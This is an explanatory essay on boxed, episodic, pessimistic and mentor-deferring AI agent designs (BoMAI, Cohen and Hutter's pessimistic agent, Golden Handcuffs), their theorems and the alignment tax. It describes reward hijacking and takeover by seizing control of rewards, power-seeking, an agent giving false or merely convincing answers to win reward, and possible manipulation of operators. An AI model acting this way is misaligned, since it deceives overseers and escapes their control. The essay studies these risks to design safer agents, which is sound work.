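# Could boxed, pessimistic and mentor-deferring AI agents do useful work and stay competitive?

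## The restricted agents and what competitiveness means

Restricted AI agents are agents whose builders limit what they can affect, how far ahead they plan, or how readily they try something new. The aim is an agent that stays safe even if nobody has managed to give it good goals. A boxed agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and acts only by showing text to a person there, so it cannot affect the outside world until that person leaves the room. An episodic agent chooses actions only to raise its reward in the current, bounded episode. A pessimistic agent values a plan by a bad outcome it cannot yet rule out instead of the likely one. Any of these agents may also defer, which means letting a mentor choose the next action. The mentor can be a person or a trusted policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions).

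Two papers define these ideas exactly. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a sealed room, short episodes and a human mentor in an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines pessimism with a mentor, without the room. Under stated assumptions, each agent in the long run does at least as well as its mentor. With high probability, BoMAI also eventually has no reason to seek power outside its room, and the pessimistic agent never causes certain kinds of event that have not happened before. Both agents are mathematical idealisations that no real computer could run, so the proofs don't establish whether a practical agent built along these lines could do valuable work, or whether anyone would choose it over an unrestricted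 agent.

### Reward and how an agent can hijack it

Both designs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which in these papers is between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues describe the method in three steps. First, people construct a reward signal meant to express their satisfaction. Then they design an algorithm that learns to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. Finally, they make sure that doing the intended task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do, which is the step most likely to fail.

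To choose well, an agent needs to predict the results of its actions. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for what the agent will observe, and what reward it will get, after each action. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of world-models and a prior, which is a probability for each of them before any evidence comes in. After every step, it multiplies each world-model's probability by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if two world-models start at 50% each, and one gave the actual observation a probability of 80% and the other 20%, their new probabilities are 80% and 20%. A world-model that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. Both papers therefore assume that the true environment is in the set, and the set has to be enormous to make that assumption safe.

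Hutter's AIXI takes this idea to its limit, and it is the example of an unrestricted agent used here. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that AIXI uses every environment that a computer program could generate as a world-model, with a prior that makes complex environments exponentially less likely than simple ones. It plans with all of them at once, weighted by their current probabilities, to maximize total reward. No other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all those environments with those weights, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text at internet scale can count as a limited approximation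 of how AIXI predicts, but they say that a significant gap remains between the theory and today's systems.

An agent this strong breaks the condition that the intended task must earn the most reward. Cohen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an agent could take over the world and neutralise the people who might stop it. It could then give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime, which is more than it could earn from the intended task. This is reward hijacking, getting reward by seizing control of how it is given instead of by doing the task. On their account, it is the correct plan for any agent that maximises reward and has the means, not a malfunction.

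In a typical system, a program called the implemented reward function turns information about the world into the number that the agent maximises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the agent may have an incentive to tamper with that program's source code or output. The paper compares this to an experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which an electrode in the pleasure centre of a rat's brain directly raised the animal's "reward". It argues that since a person can see how such tampering produces reward, there is no principled reason why a future learning system could not discover it too.

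This rests on a broader claim, Omohundro's 2008 instrumental convergence thesis, that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power because power makes almost any goal easier to reach. The argument holds only if the agent actually plans to maximise reward, counts reward far enough ahead for seizing power to be worthwhile, and thinks success is likely enough to try. Each restricted design works by removing at least one of these conditions.

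### How the restrictions answer reward hijacking

BoMAI's room and short episodes remove the reward for gaining power in the outside world. No information leaves the room while the door is shut. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. What the agent wrote can influence the outside world only through what a person does after leaving the room, and by then the agent has already received all the reward it was acting to get.

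Neither the sealed room nor the short episodes would be enough alone. An agent in a sealed room that also counted next year's reward would have a reason to talk someone into helping it later. An agent with short episodes and a network connection could benefit from whatever it seized before the episode ended. Even with both restrictions, the agent must correctly predict that outside power is useless to it. It has to learn this from experience, and much of the safety proof is about that learning.

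Pessimism makes an agent less willing to try new plans. Suppose a familiar plan reliably earns a reward of 0.6, and another plan has never been tried. One world-model, with 90% of the probability, predicts a reward of 1 for the new plan, and another, with the remaining 10%, predicts 0. An ordinary Bayesian agent calculates an expected reward of 0.9 and tries the new plan. A pessimistic agent that considers both world-models plausible uses the worse prediction, values the new plan at 0, and stays with the familiar one. It does this without being told what the danger is, which appeals to Cohen and Hutter because designers cannot list every bad outcome in a complex environment in advance. Seizing control of the reward is also an untried plan, so the pessimistic agent will avoid it as long as some world-model it still considers plausible predicts that the attempt will go badly.

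By the same arithmetic, the agent also rejects good new plans. If it never tries a new plan, it never gets evidence against the pessimistic world-model, so it could go on earning 0.6 forever. The mentor can prevent this by taking the untried action in the agent's place. The agent then sees the result and shifts probability away from the world-models that predicted it wrongly. BoMAI also uses a mentor for exploration, but it plans with the single world-model it currently finds most probable, so it isn't pessimistic.

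BoMAI thus has two people attached to it, with different jobs. The operator sits in the room, reads the agent's output, types replies and gives the reward. The mentor chooses actions in the agent's place when the agent defers. One might take the operator for a guard, but Cohen and colleagues say that having a human in the loop is not a safety measure. For simple tasks a program could hand out the reward. The operator is there because some tasks, such as proposing a promising research agenda, have no known automatic test, and somebody has to judge the result. The operator's judgement therefore determines what the agent learns to produce, while the mentor's skill sets the level that the theorems say the agent will at least reach. (The pessimistic agent's definition has no operator in it. Rewards simply arrive with the observations.)

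### Alignment tax and competitiveness

Each of these restrictions gives something up, and the loss is usually called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra amount developers give up to ensure that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. They may give up money, developer time, computation or performance. If the tax is zero, developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned system. If aligning a system removes all of its performance, they can only choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. Restricted agents should be compared with the best unrestricted design that anyone can build, which may be very different from the same program with its restrictions removed.

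Some people think the tax can be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) rests largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. The method made models less toxic and much more useful, and the leading companies all adopted it. One commenter objected that the raters were rewarding helpfulness along with harmlessness, and that a developer who dropped the harmlessness part would probably get an even more capable model. Either way, the example is little evidence about boxes and mentors, because human feedback teaches a model to give answers its users prefer, while a sealed room takes away the agent's access to the world and gives users only safety in return.

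"Competitive" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a restricted agent could pass on one and fail on another.

Competitiveness can mean usefulness per unit of computation. Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, measures a loss of performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the alignment tax is 100%.

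Competitiveness can also mean costing no more than rivals to build and run, including the hours of operators and mentors, or being available as early as rivals. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a forum post that was in circulation by December 2019, calls these resource-competitiveness and date-competitiveness. In one imaginable world, safe systems arrive on time and are just as powerful as unsafe ones, but cost substantially more. In another, they would cost about the same, but for some dangerous period people can build powerful unsafe systems and nobody knows how to build a safe one. The post's author worried more about safe systems arriving late than about their cost.

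Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated performance from cost as well, and argued that which kind matters depends on how AI develops. Suppose that some level of capability sets off very rapid self-improvement inside a single laboratory. A project that takes 100 days longer to build its system then loses, even if that system would be twice as capable at half the price. If AI agents instead take over the economy gradually, across several decades, those 100 days hardly matter, and price and performance decide the outcome.

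A commenter on *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* preferred a single figure, "competitive with X% overhead", arguing that money can usually buy performance. That assumption is reasonable for many technologies but seems less reliable for restricted agents, because money can't replace some of what they lose. For example, buying a bigger computer wouldn't let a boxed agent see more of the world than its operator types in.

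*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* also gives a reason to expect the tax to be large. It conjectures that the most advanced AI will come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives in the best environments, and that a system missing any one of these will suffer "a major competitiveness penalty". Designers choose a boxed episodic agent's objective and environment for safety, so the conjecture, if true, applies to it directly. But the post offers no measurements. One commenter discussed a closely related question, whether an agent trained to play a video game would lose much skill by also learning to answer questions. The commenter called this an empirical question and guessed that with care the loss would be small.

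### Parity or sufficiency

A restricted agent may not have to keep up with its rivals, although all of this assumes that it does. Parity means matching unrestricted agents at every task and in every market, at a similar price. Sufficiency means being good enough for one valuable job. An agent can fall far short of parity and still be sufficient, and people who disagree about restricted agents are often applying different standards.

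Leike makes the clearest argument for sufficiency, which concerns AI systems that do alignment research. He writes that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch to a cheaper supplier, but a system doing alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers. Suppose the computation for the research needed for each new generation of AI costs 1% as much as developing that generation. A 1,000% tax on the research would raise this to 11%, which is expensive but affordable. Leike concludes that a tax of 10 times or even 100 times could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

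Leike's total would no longer be small if each generation of systems had a much higher alignment tax than the one before, because the taxes would compound. Even with a small total, developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind the growth in capabilities, and Leike expects that to be very hard to coordinate.

In the discussion under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, a participant made a similar argument about a different safety scheme, which trains AI to imitate people and then scales the result up. The participant conceded that such a system would be substantially less capable than a full superintelligence, but thought this acceptable because people could use it to help solve the alignment problem and then to help build something better. For this to work, the weaker system has to be able to do the research, and it has to finish before somebody else deploys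 the stronger and less safe one. So if a weaker system is sufficient, it doesn't have to match the stronger one's performance, but it does have to finish in time. That depends in particular on the lead, the time by which the foremost developer is ahead of the next.

Supporters of restricted agents hold that such agents could do research valuable enough to justify their cost, even if unrestricted agents remain more capable. Cohen and colleagues even speculate that BoMAI's performance would be "vastly superhuman". Critics hold that the restrictions remove much of what would make an advanced agent useful, and that developers in a race would reject the weaker design whatever has been proved about it. The two sides disagree about whether an operator can tell good research from research that is merely convincing, how much useful work a sealed room and short episodes rule out, how much an agent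 loses by being cautious and asking for help, and whether developers under competition would accept a less capable agent.

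## How the boxed episodic agent works and how well it is proved to perform

BoMAI runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step it displays a short text on a screen, and the operator answers with a text and a reward. To leave early, the operator presses a button, and the door unlocks only after the computer has filled in the remaining steps with blank observations and zero rewards. If the operator leaves with 40 of 100 steps to go, the agent can earn at most 60 of 100 points. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts the next episode.

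The agent gets zero reward once the operator leaves the room, which can give it an incentive to answer falsely. A commenter on Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), the forum post that introduced the design, imagined asking the agent whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent would still earn more reward by answering no, because an operator who hears "yes" will leave. Cohen accepted the point. The agent can only do tasks that an operator can turn into a reward without leaving the room.

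The safety proof assumes that the room is sealed, and Cohen and colleagues sketch a design for it. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They think a nation or a large company could easily afford this, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's. One commenter on the forum post called the design thorough but still wouldn't trust it to hold a superintelligent system, since there may be ways of sending information that nobody has thought of.

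Before each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model that is most probable given everything it has seen in all past episodes. It then works out which plan has the highest expected total reward for that episode alone, according to that model, and follows the plan until the episode ends. The plan covers what to print next for anything the operator might type.

The agent is therefore episodic only in how it plans, and it remembers earlier episodes. In episode 500, it can use something the operator typed in episode 3. If a researcher tests one of its proposals and comes back with the results, it will learn from them. But it won't accept a lower reward in episode 500 to get a higher one in episode 501.

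### When the mentor takes over

An agent that plans only for the current episode has no reason to try something now so as to do better later. BoMAI's exploration therefore has to come from a separate rule. Before each episode the agent makes a random draw. With some probability the mentor chooses every action in that episode, and otherwise the agent follows its own plan. The probability is

min{1, η × expected information gain}

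where η is a positive constant that the designers set.

The agent calculates the information gain by estimating how far an episode led by the mentor would shift two sets of probabilities, one over world-models and one over the policies the mentor might be following. Suppose only two hypotheses remain, each with a 50% probability, and one such episode would settle which is true. The expected gain is 1 bit, so with η = 0.5 the mentor takes over with a probability of 50%. If the agent is already 99% sure of one hypothesis, the expected gain is about 0.08 bits, and the probability that the mentor takes over drops to 4%.

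Cohen explained in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the agent doesn't explore by itself because the clever exploration rules he had considered were unsafe. An agent following one of them would have to try killing everyone to check that this isn't a hidden source of reward. He added that BoMAI can eventually do at least as well as whatever policy does the exploring, which is why the guarantee compares it with the mentor.

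Theorem 1 limits how often the agent calls on the mentor. Under the theorem, the sum of p² over infinitely many episodes has a finite expected value, where p is the exploration probability in each episode.

The proof relies on the fact that, over all episodes, the agent can't expect to gain more information than its initial uncertainty, which is the entropy of its prior, Ent(w). The information it expects from an episode is at least p times the gain it would expect if the mentor took over. Since p is at most η times that gain, p² is at most η times the information expected from the episode. So if Ent(w) is finite, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite too.

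That argument uses the agent's own expectations, which may be wrong. To get to the real world, the authors note that the agent's beliefs are a weighted average over all its hypotheses. The true environment and the mentor's actual policy together have a weight of w(mentor) × w(truth) in that average. Squares are never negative, so the true expected sum multiplied by this weight can't be larger than the whole average. Dividing by the weight gives

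expected sum of p² ≤ η·Ent(w) / (w(mentor)·w(truth)).

If either weight were zero, the bound would be infinite. This is one reason the bound requires the Prior Support Assumption, that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior probability.

The expected number of mentor-led episodes can grow without limit even when the sum of squares is finite. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.6, but the expected number of mentor-led episodes would keep growing slowly, reaching about 14 after a million episodes. Cohen and colleagues summarize the theorem as essentially meaning that p falls faster than 1/√i. That is roughly right, though the theorem allows occasional spikes above that rate. They suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor. Developers could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the agent, but they would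 lose any guarantee that it keeps improving.

### How weak the constants are

The bound is finite but can be enormous. Suppose the prior gives a weight of 2^-50 to the true environment and 2^-50 to the mentor's true policy. Dividing η·Ent(w) by the product of these weights, 2^-100, multiplies it by about 10^30. If η·Ent(w) equaled 1, the theorem would allow the mentor to run all of the first 10^30 episodes, which at a minute each would take about 100 trillion times the age of the universe.

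This is only an upper bound, and the agent might need its mentor far less than it allows, because the proof keeps only the true term of the weighted average and drops the others. Nobody can run BoMAI to find out. The theorem therefore gives a developer no useful estimate of the mentor's hours, but it also isn't evidence that the hours would be long. Designers could shrink the bound by choosing a smaller η, but the agent would then call the mentor less readily and take longer to learn what the mentor can teach it.

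### Matching the mentor's reward

Theorem 4 is the performance guarantee. For any positive margin, however small, BoMAI's expected reward is, with probability 1, lower than the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

The proof first shows that the agent becomes good at predicting what would happen if the mentor ran the episode. If its most probable world-model kept getting this wrong, the agent would still have something to learn from an episode with the mentor, and the exploration probability would stay above some positive level. Theorem 1 rules that out, so the errors must shrink to zero. The agent also becomes good at predicting the results of its own plans. It sees those results all the time, and an earlier theorem by Hutter shows that the predictions of the most probable hypothesis approach the truth if the truth had a positive prior probability.

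Suppose the agent's forecasts of total reward are within 0.01 of the truth, both for its own plan and for the mentor's policy. The agent chose the plan with the highest forecast, so that forecast is at least as high as the one for the mentor's policy. Its true expected reward is therefore at most 0.02 below the mentor's, and this gap closes as the forecasts improve.

None of this makes the agent accurate about plans that neither it nor the mentor would follow. If its world-model wrongly rates an excellent plan as poor, that plan may never be tried. The theorem therefore guarantees only mentor-level performance, and the paper's expectation of superhuman performance is presented as speculation.

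The theorem also compares what the agent earns with what the mentor would earn by taking over at the start of the current episode, given everything that has happened so far. If an early episode did lasting damage, the mentor would start from the damaged state too, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem doesn't limit the total regret either, since the number of bad episodes is finite but can be arbitrarily large.

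Cohen and colleagues call Theorem 4 "Human-Level Intelligence", but it is about reward, not correct answers. The operator sets the reward, so the agent has an incentive to be convincing, but it has an incentive to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. If a mentor honestly says that a question is still open and gets a reward of 0.4, while the agent gives a confident wrong answer and gets 0.9, the agent has beaten the mentor by the theorem's measure.

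In response, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposes two variants of BoMAI that aim at correct answers. One builds on AI safety via debate, in which two agents argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question and the one that persuades the human judge gets the reward. In an ordinary debate, either agent would benefit from seizing power and settling the matter by force. This variant therefore puts both agents and the judge in the sealed room, and both agents lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

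The other variant has no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability that it will happen. The agent chooses what to tell the operator so that these forecasts are as accurate as possible. Its score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 90% for an event that does happen scores about -0.1, and a forecast of 50% scores about -0.7. The agent also reads a log of how earlier events turned out, but it predicts future entries as if its actions couldn't affect them, so it has no reason to rig the events. The paper describes both variants informally and proves no theorems about them.

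### Why the agent should stop seeking outside power

BoMAI has to learn that power outside the room is useless to it, and experience alone may not be enough to teach it that.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the reward the operator enters is stored as a number in the computer's memory. In one world-model, the agent receives what the operator typed, and in another, it receives whatever the memory cell contains. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models predict the same rewards, so no amount of evidence can distinguish them. But they lead to different plans. An agent using the memory-cell model might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that later changes the number in the cell.

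Evidence can't distinguish between such models, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that uses a tape as its memory. During an episode, the machine can work only on a tape with a limited number of cells, ℓ. Between episodes it has unlimited tape, but it can't output observations or rewards. The prior probability of a world-model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a world-model that needs 20 more cells than another during the episode starts out about a million times less probable.

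The penalty favours world-models that treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut. These models lose no accuracy, because they can update the state of the outside world between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised. A world-model in which this episode's reward depends on outside events has to track those events as well as the room, which should take more memory cells.

That "should" is an assumption, called the Space Requirements Assumption, and the safety result depends on it. A world-model counts as benign if the reward it predicts for an episode doesn't depend on any outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Under this assumption, every world-model that isn't benign, but is accurate enough about the results of the agent's actual behaviour, needs more memory during the episode than the true world-model does.

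Theorem 5 then follows. The agent's most probable world-model eventually becomes accurate and, if β is small enough, very probably ends up using no more memory than the true world-model. By the assumption, any world-model that meets both conditions is benign. So the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign world-models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The evidence for the assumption is thin, and the paper doesn't claim to settle the matter. It compares ten simple control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments, using the smallest neural network that had performed above the median on each. The networks tended to be larger for environments with more variables, ranging from 8 units in the widest layer for an environment with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another environment with 24 variables needed only 400 units, so something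 other than the number of variables matters a lot. None of these comparisons is between a room and the same room plus its surroundings, which is what the assumption is about. The paper names that comparison as the next test but reports finding no data for it.

The AAAI paper didn't fully specify the prior, and Theorem 1 holds only if the prior's entropy is finite. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues fully specified a prior that also penalises a machine for its number of internal states, because doubling that number is as good as adding a memory cell. They proved that this prior's entropy is finite.

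The memory penalty makes the bound on the mentor's work much looser. The true environment includes a room with a person in it, and a world-model that predicts it exactly will need a lot of memory. If it needs even 1,000 cells, then with β = 1/2 its prior weight is at most about 2^-1000, far below the 2^-50 in the earlier example. Theorem 5 needs a smaller β, which lowers the weight further. So making the safety result more certain also loosens the guaranteed limit on exploration.

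Even a benign world-model doesn't rule out every kind of harm. Cohen and colleagues consider whether the agent could blackmail the operator by threatening damage in the outside world. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. One commenter on the forum post worried about accidental harm. To win high rewards, the agent might talk the operator into a persuasive but harmful world view, which the operator would then spread. Cohen thought this was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because the agent would have no incentive to cause one. His answer is reasonable, but Theorem 5 is about the agent's incentives and doesn't cover side effects.

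### What "eventually" leaves open

Theorems 4 and 5 hold from some episode onwards, but neither gives a way to calculate which one. Before then, BoMAI could plan any finite number of times with a world-model that gives it a reason to seek outside power. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* explained why this doesn't contradict the theorem. Each time a faulty world-model makes the agent do something strange, the model loses some probability, so its influence must eventually end. But this assumes that people can run enough episodes without one of them going irreversibly wrong.

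An early version of the design had this kind of weakness. Its prior penalised computation time instead of memory. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a world-model could avoid most of the penalty by computing its predictions in advance and storing them in a table. The theorem about the limit was still true, but the penalty would have had no effect until after an unimaginably large number of episodes. Cohen first revised the prior and later replaced it with one that penalises memory.

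The paper gives only an informal argument for the early episodes. The agent should learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and according to the paper, people could easily drill this into it during the episodes that the mentor leads. Dangerous plans need detailed knowledge of the outside world, which the agent never sees directly and should pick up much later. This seems plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but it would be less convincing for a practical version built on a language model, which would know a great deal about the outside world before its first episode.

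Cohen considered letting the mentor run all the early episodes in the earlier version of the design, but this wouldn't completely solve the problem. With enough mentor-led episodes, the agent would be benign the first time it took control, but it might not stay benign in the period that followed. The agent learns how its own plans turn out by carrying them out, and it can't do that while the mentor is in charge. Cohen took some comfort in thinking that the agent would be dangerous during this period only if it was confused about the world.

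He suspects that BoMAI would be unambitious for its whole lifetime. He put "asymptotically" in the title because he had proved only the limit.

### Why nobody can run it

No realistic amount of computation would be enough to run BoMAI, mainly because the Prior Support Assumption requires so many world-models that the agent would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. It would then have to search a set of plans that grows exponentially with the episode's length. Christiano objected that people given as much computation would probably do better.

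Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, the rule for playing a game perfectly by considering every possible continuation. Minimax is unworkable for a game like chess, but it came before practical programs such as AlphaZero. In the forum discussion, Cohen expected that a practical version of BoMAI would replace the exhaustive search with something like Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play. He said that each approximation would have to be checked to see whether it broke the safety result, and he left that work for later.

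## How pessimistic agents use a mentor and what their guarantees cost

A pessimistic agent doesn't need a sealed room. It can act directly on the world, it has no episodes, and its safety theorem doesn't depend on how much memory a world-model needs. But the performance results that Cohen and Hutter proved for their 2020 agent hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes. Golden Handcuffs, a design that appeared in April 2026, has finite-time bounds, and calculations from them show that its guarantees allow an enormous amount of mentor time and lost reward.

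### How the 2020 agent chooses and defers

Without episodes, the agent plans over its whole future but counts distant rewards less. It multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a plan is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by their current probability and selects from the top until their combined probability exceeds β. A plan's pessimistic value is the lowest value that any selected world-model predicts for it. The agent prefers the plan with the highest pessimistic value.

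Designers set how pessimistic the agent is by choosing β. In the earlier example, the familiar plan is worth 0.6, and the untried plan is worth 1 under a world-model with 90% of the probability and 0 under another with 10%. If β is 0.85, the first world-model covers it alone, so the agent values the untried plan at 1 and tries it. If β is 0.95, the agent must also include the second world-model, so it values the untried plan at 0 and stays with the familiar one.

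Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor. It randomly draws a world-model and a guess about the mentor's policy, both according to its current probabilities, and calculates what such a mentor would earn in such a world. If the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, which might be drawn evenly between 0 and 2, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also defers whenever every plan has a pessimistic value of 0.

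In the example with β = 0.95, suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the mentor would try the new plan. It then has a 45% chance of drawing both the favourable world-model and a mentor who tries the plan. That mentor would earn 1 against the agent's 0.6, and there is a 20% chance that this difference of 0.4 exceeds the margin. The agent therefore has a 9% chance of deferring at this step. If the mentor tries the plan and it goes badly, the agent learns from the result, but the plan still causes real harm.

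In Cohen and Hutter's design, the caution comes from the agent's pessimism rather than from using the mentor as a guard. A mentor who would never stumble into a complicated disaster might still fail to recognise that someone else's actions were leading to one.

### Catching up with the mentor

In the long run, the value of the agent's policy falls short of the mentor's by no more than an arbitrarily small margin (Corollary 6 of the 2020 paper), and the probability that the agent defers goes to zero (Corollary 7). Both results hold with probability 1. Like BoMAI's results, they need the Prior Support Assumption. They also assume that the true rewards always stay above some fixed positive number. If people broke this rule about rewards, the performance results would fail, but the safety result would still hold.

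The proof is similar to BoMAI's, but it has to cover every world-model the agent selects. Eventually all of these models predict the results of the agent's own behaviour well, so even the most pessimistic prediction is close to the truth. If the mentor could keep getting clearly more reward than the agent, the agent would keep deferring, and the models' predictions about the mentor's policy would converge too. The pessimistic value of copying the mentor would then rise above that of the agent's own plan, and the agent would switch to copying the mentor.

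How long this takes is unknown. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent that it queries the mentor finitely many times. The theorem is weaker, because the probability of deferring can go to zero while the expected number of deferrals grows forever, as with BoMAI. Cohen and Hutter would have liked bounds for finite times, but they explain that nobody can bound regret against the best possible policy in every environment, because some contain traps from which an agent can't recover.

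The agent can also beat its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. At any level of pessimism β, the agent ends up picking heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether an extremely pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and this example shows that it wouldn't.

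### Events that have never happened before

Theorem 11, the safety result, covers any event that a program can recognise from the agent's history and latest action, within limits on time and memory that depend on which world-models the designers include. In the forum post, Cohen's example of an event is "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. A high enough β makes it as probable as they like that the agent will never take an action that immediately causes the event unless the mentor has already taken one.

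The proof uses an imaginary twin of the true world-model. The twin makes the same predictions as the truth until the event happens, and after that it predicts a reward of 0 forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, no evidence can separate the two, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction of the truth's probability. The truth's own probability is unlikely ever to fall far. (The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.) With a high enough β, the twin therefore stays in the agent's selection. Any plan that begins by causing the event then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent picks another plan, or defers if there is no better one. The result is

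probability of failure ≤ (1 − β) / w(twin),

where w(twin) is the twin's prior probability.

Because of the word "immediately", the theorem can hold even when the agent causes a disaster. The agent could start a process that will cause a disaster 500 steps later, whatever anybody does in the meantime. With γ = 0.99, everything more than 500 steps away makes up less than 1% of a plan's value, so the twin's prediction of zero reward from then on hardly counts against the plan. When the disaster arrives, every available action completes the event. The agent defers, the mentor takes the last action, and the theorem still holds. Cohen points out that taking an action which will eventually cause the disaster is also an event, so the theorem can apply to that, but this event may be too complex for the limits that cover the disaster itself.

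The coin example has the same feature. Cohen and Hutter imagine an observer trying to tell whether the choices come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased towards heads. The observer would probably never become 99% sure of a bias if the mentor made every choice, but is certain to eventually if the agent is in charge. This doesn't contradict Theorem 11, because with a high β the mentor will usually make the choice that tips the observer over 99%, even though the agent's preference for heads brought the observer to that point.

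The theorem also no longer rules out the agent causing the event once a mentor has caused it, whether by accident or because it was reasonable at the time. Under a related corollary, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor has no chance of taking, provided a program can recognise such actions within the limits. This guarantee would be strong with a mentor that follows strict rules, but weak with a human who has a tiny chance of doing almost anything.

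### How much pessimism the theorem needs

The formula for the probability of failure shows how close to 1 β has to be. Suppose the true world-model has a prior probability of 2^-100, and the twin's program needs 20 more bits to recognise the event, which makes the twin about a million times less probable. Then w(twin) is 2^-120. To get the probability of failure below 1%, the designers have to bring 1 − β below about 7.5 × 10^-39, so the agent has to plan around extremely improbable world-models.

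Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first N actions and then treating the agent's beliefs at that point as its new prior. By then, the truth might have a probability of 50%. The ratio of the twin's probability to the truth's would be unchanged, so the twin would have a probability of about one in two million, and 1 − β would need to be below about 5 × 10^-9. That is a huge improvement, but the agent would still be extremely cautious.

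Cohen and Hutter's informal argument that their agent would be useful assumes a much less pessimistic version of it. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed. A 99% pessimistic agent could use those patterns, so it should outperform a human mentor. There would be no reason to expect that of an AI trained only to imitate the mentor. This argument is hard to combine with Theorem 11, however, because at β = 0.99 the theorem guarantees nothing about an event whose twin has a prior probability below 1%. In the forum post on the agent, Cohen wrote that he didn't know how useful it would be at a level of pessimism that people could be confident was safe.

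He thought that much less pessimism might be enough to prevent reward hijacking. In one world-model, rewards might depend on how satisfied the people in charge are, and in another, on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that gave the keyboard model enough weight would seize the keyboard if it could. A pessimistic agent would be deterred as long as the satisfaction model was among those it considered, because that model predicts little reward for a takeover. Both models could easily have substantial probability, so a moderate β would be enough. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and don't claim to have proved it. They add that, in the spirit of pessimism, reassuring arguments should have to be more rigorous than worrying ones.

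### The Golden Handcuffs agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent gets its caution from an imaginary penalty. Its true rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes world-models in which the reward can fall to −L, where L is a large number that the designers set. The agent plans as AIXI does, by averaging over all its world-models, and doesn't single out the worst of them. After a long run of good rewards, it has a lot to lose from any new scheme that might lead to −L. (In business, golden handcuffs are pay arrangements that make it expensive to leave a job.)

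If the agent assigns probability p to a plan yielding −L forever, that plan's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,024, a new plan that would otherwise earn 1 becomes worse than a safe plan earning 0.6 once p passes about 0.04%, so the agent keeps to the safe plan. It hands control to a mentor when even its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less. This must happen if every plan carries a probability of at least 2/(L + 1), or about 0.2%, of yielding −L forever.

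These safety deferrals can't go on forever, because every false alarm is a failed prediction. The agent expected punishment, none came, and the world-models that predicted it lost probability. Theorem 3 puts the expected number of steps with a safety deferral at no more than

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. With L = 1,024, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^-100, this is about 7.1 million steps.

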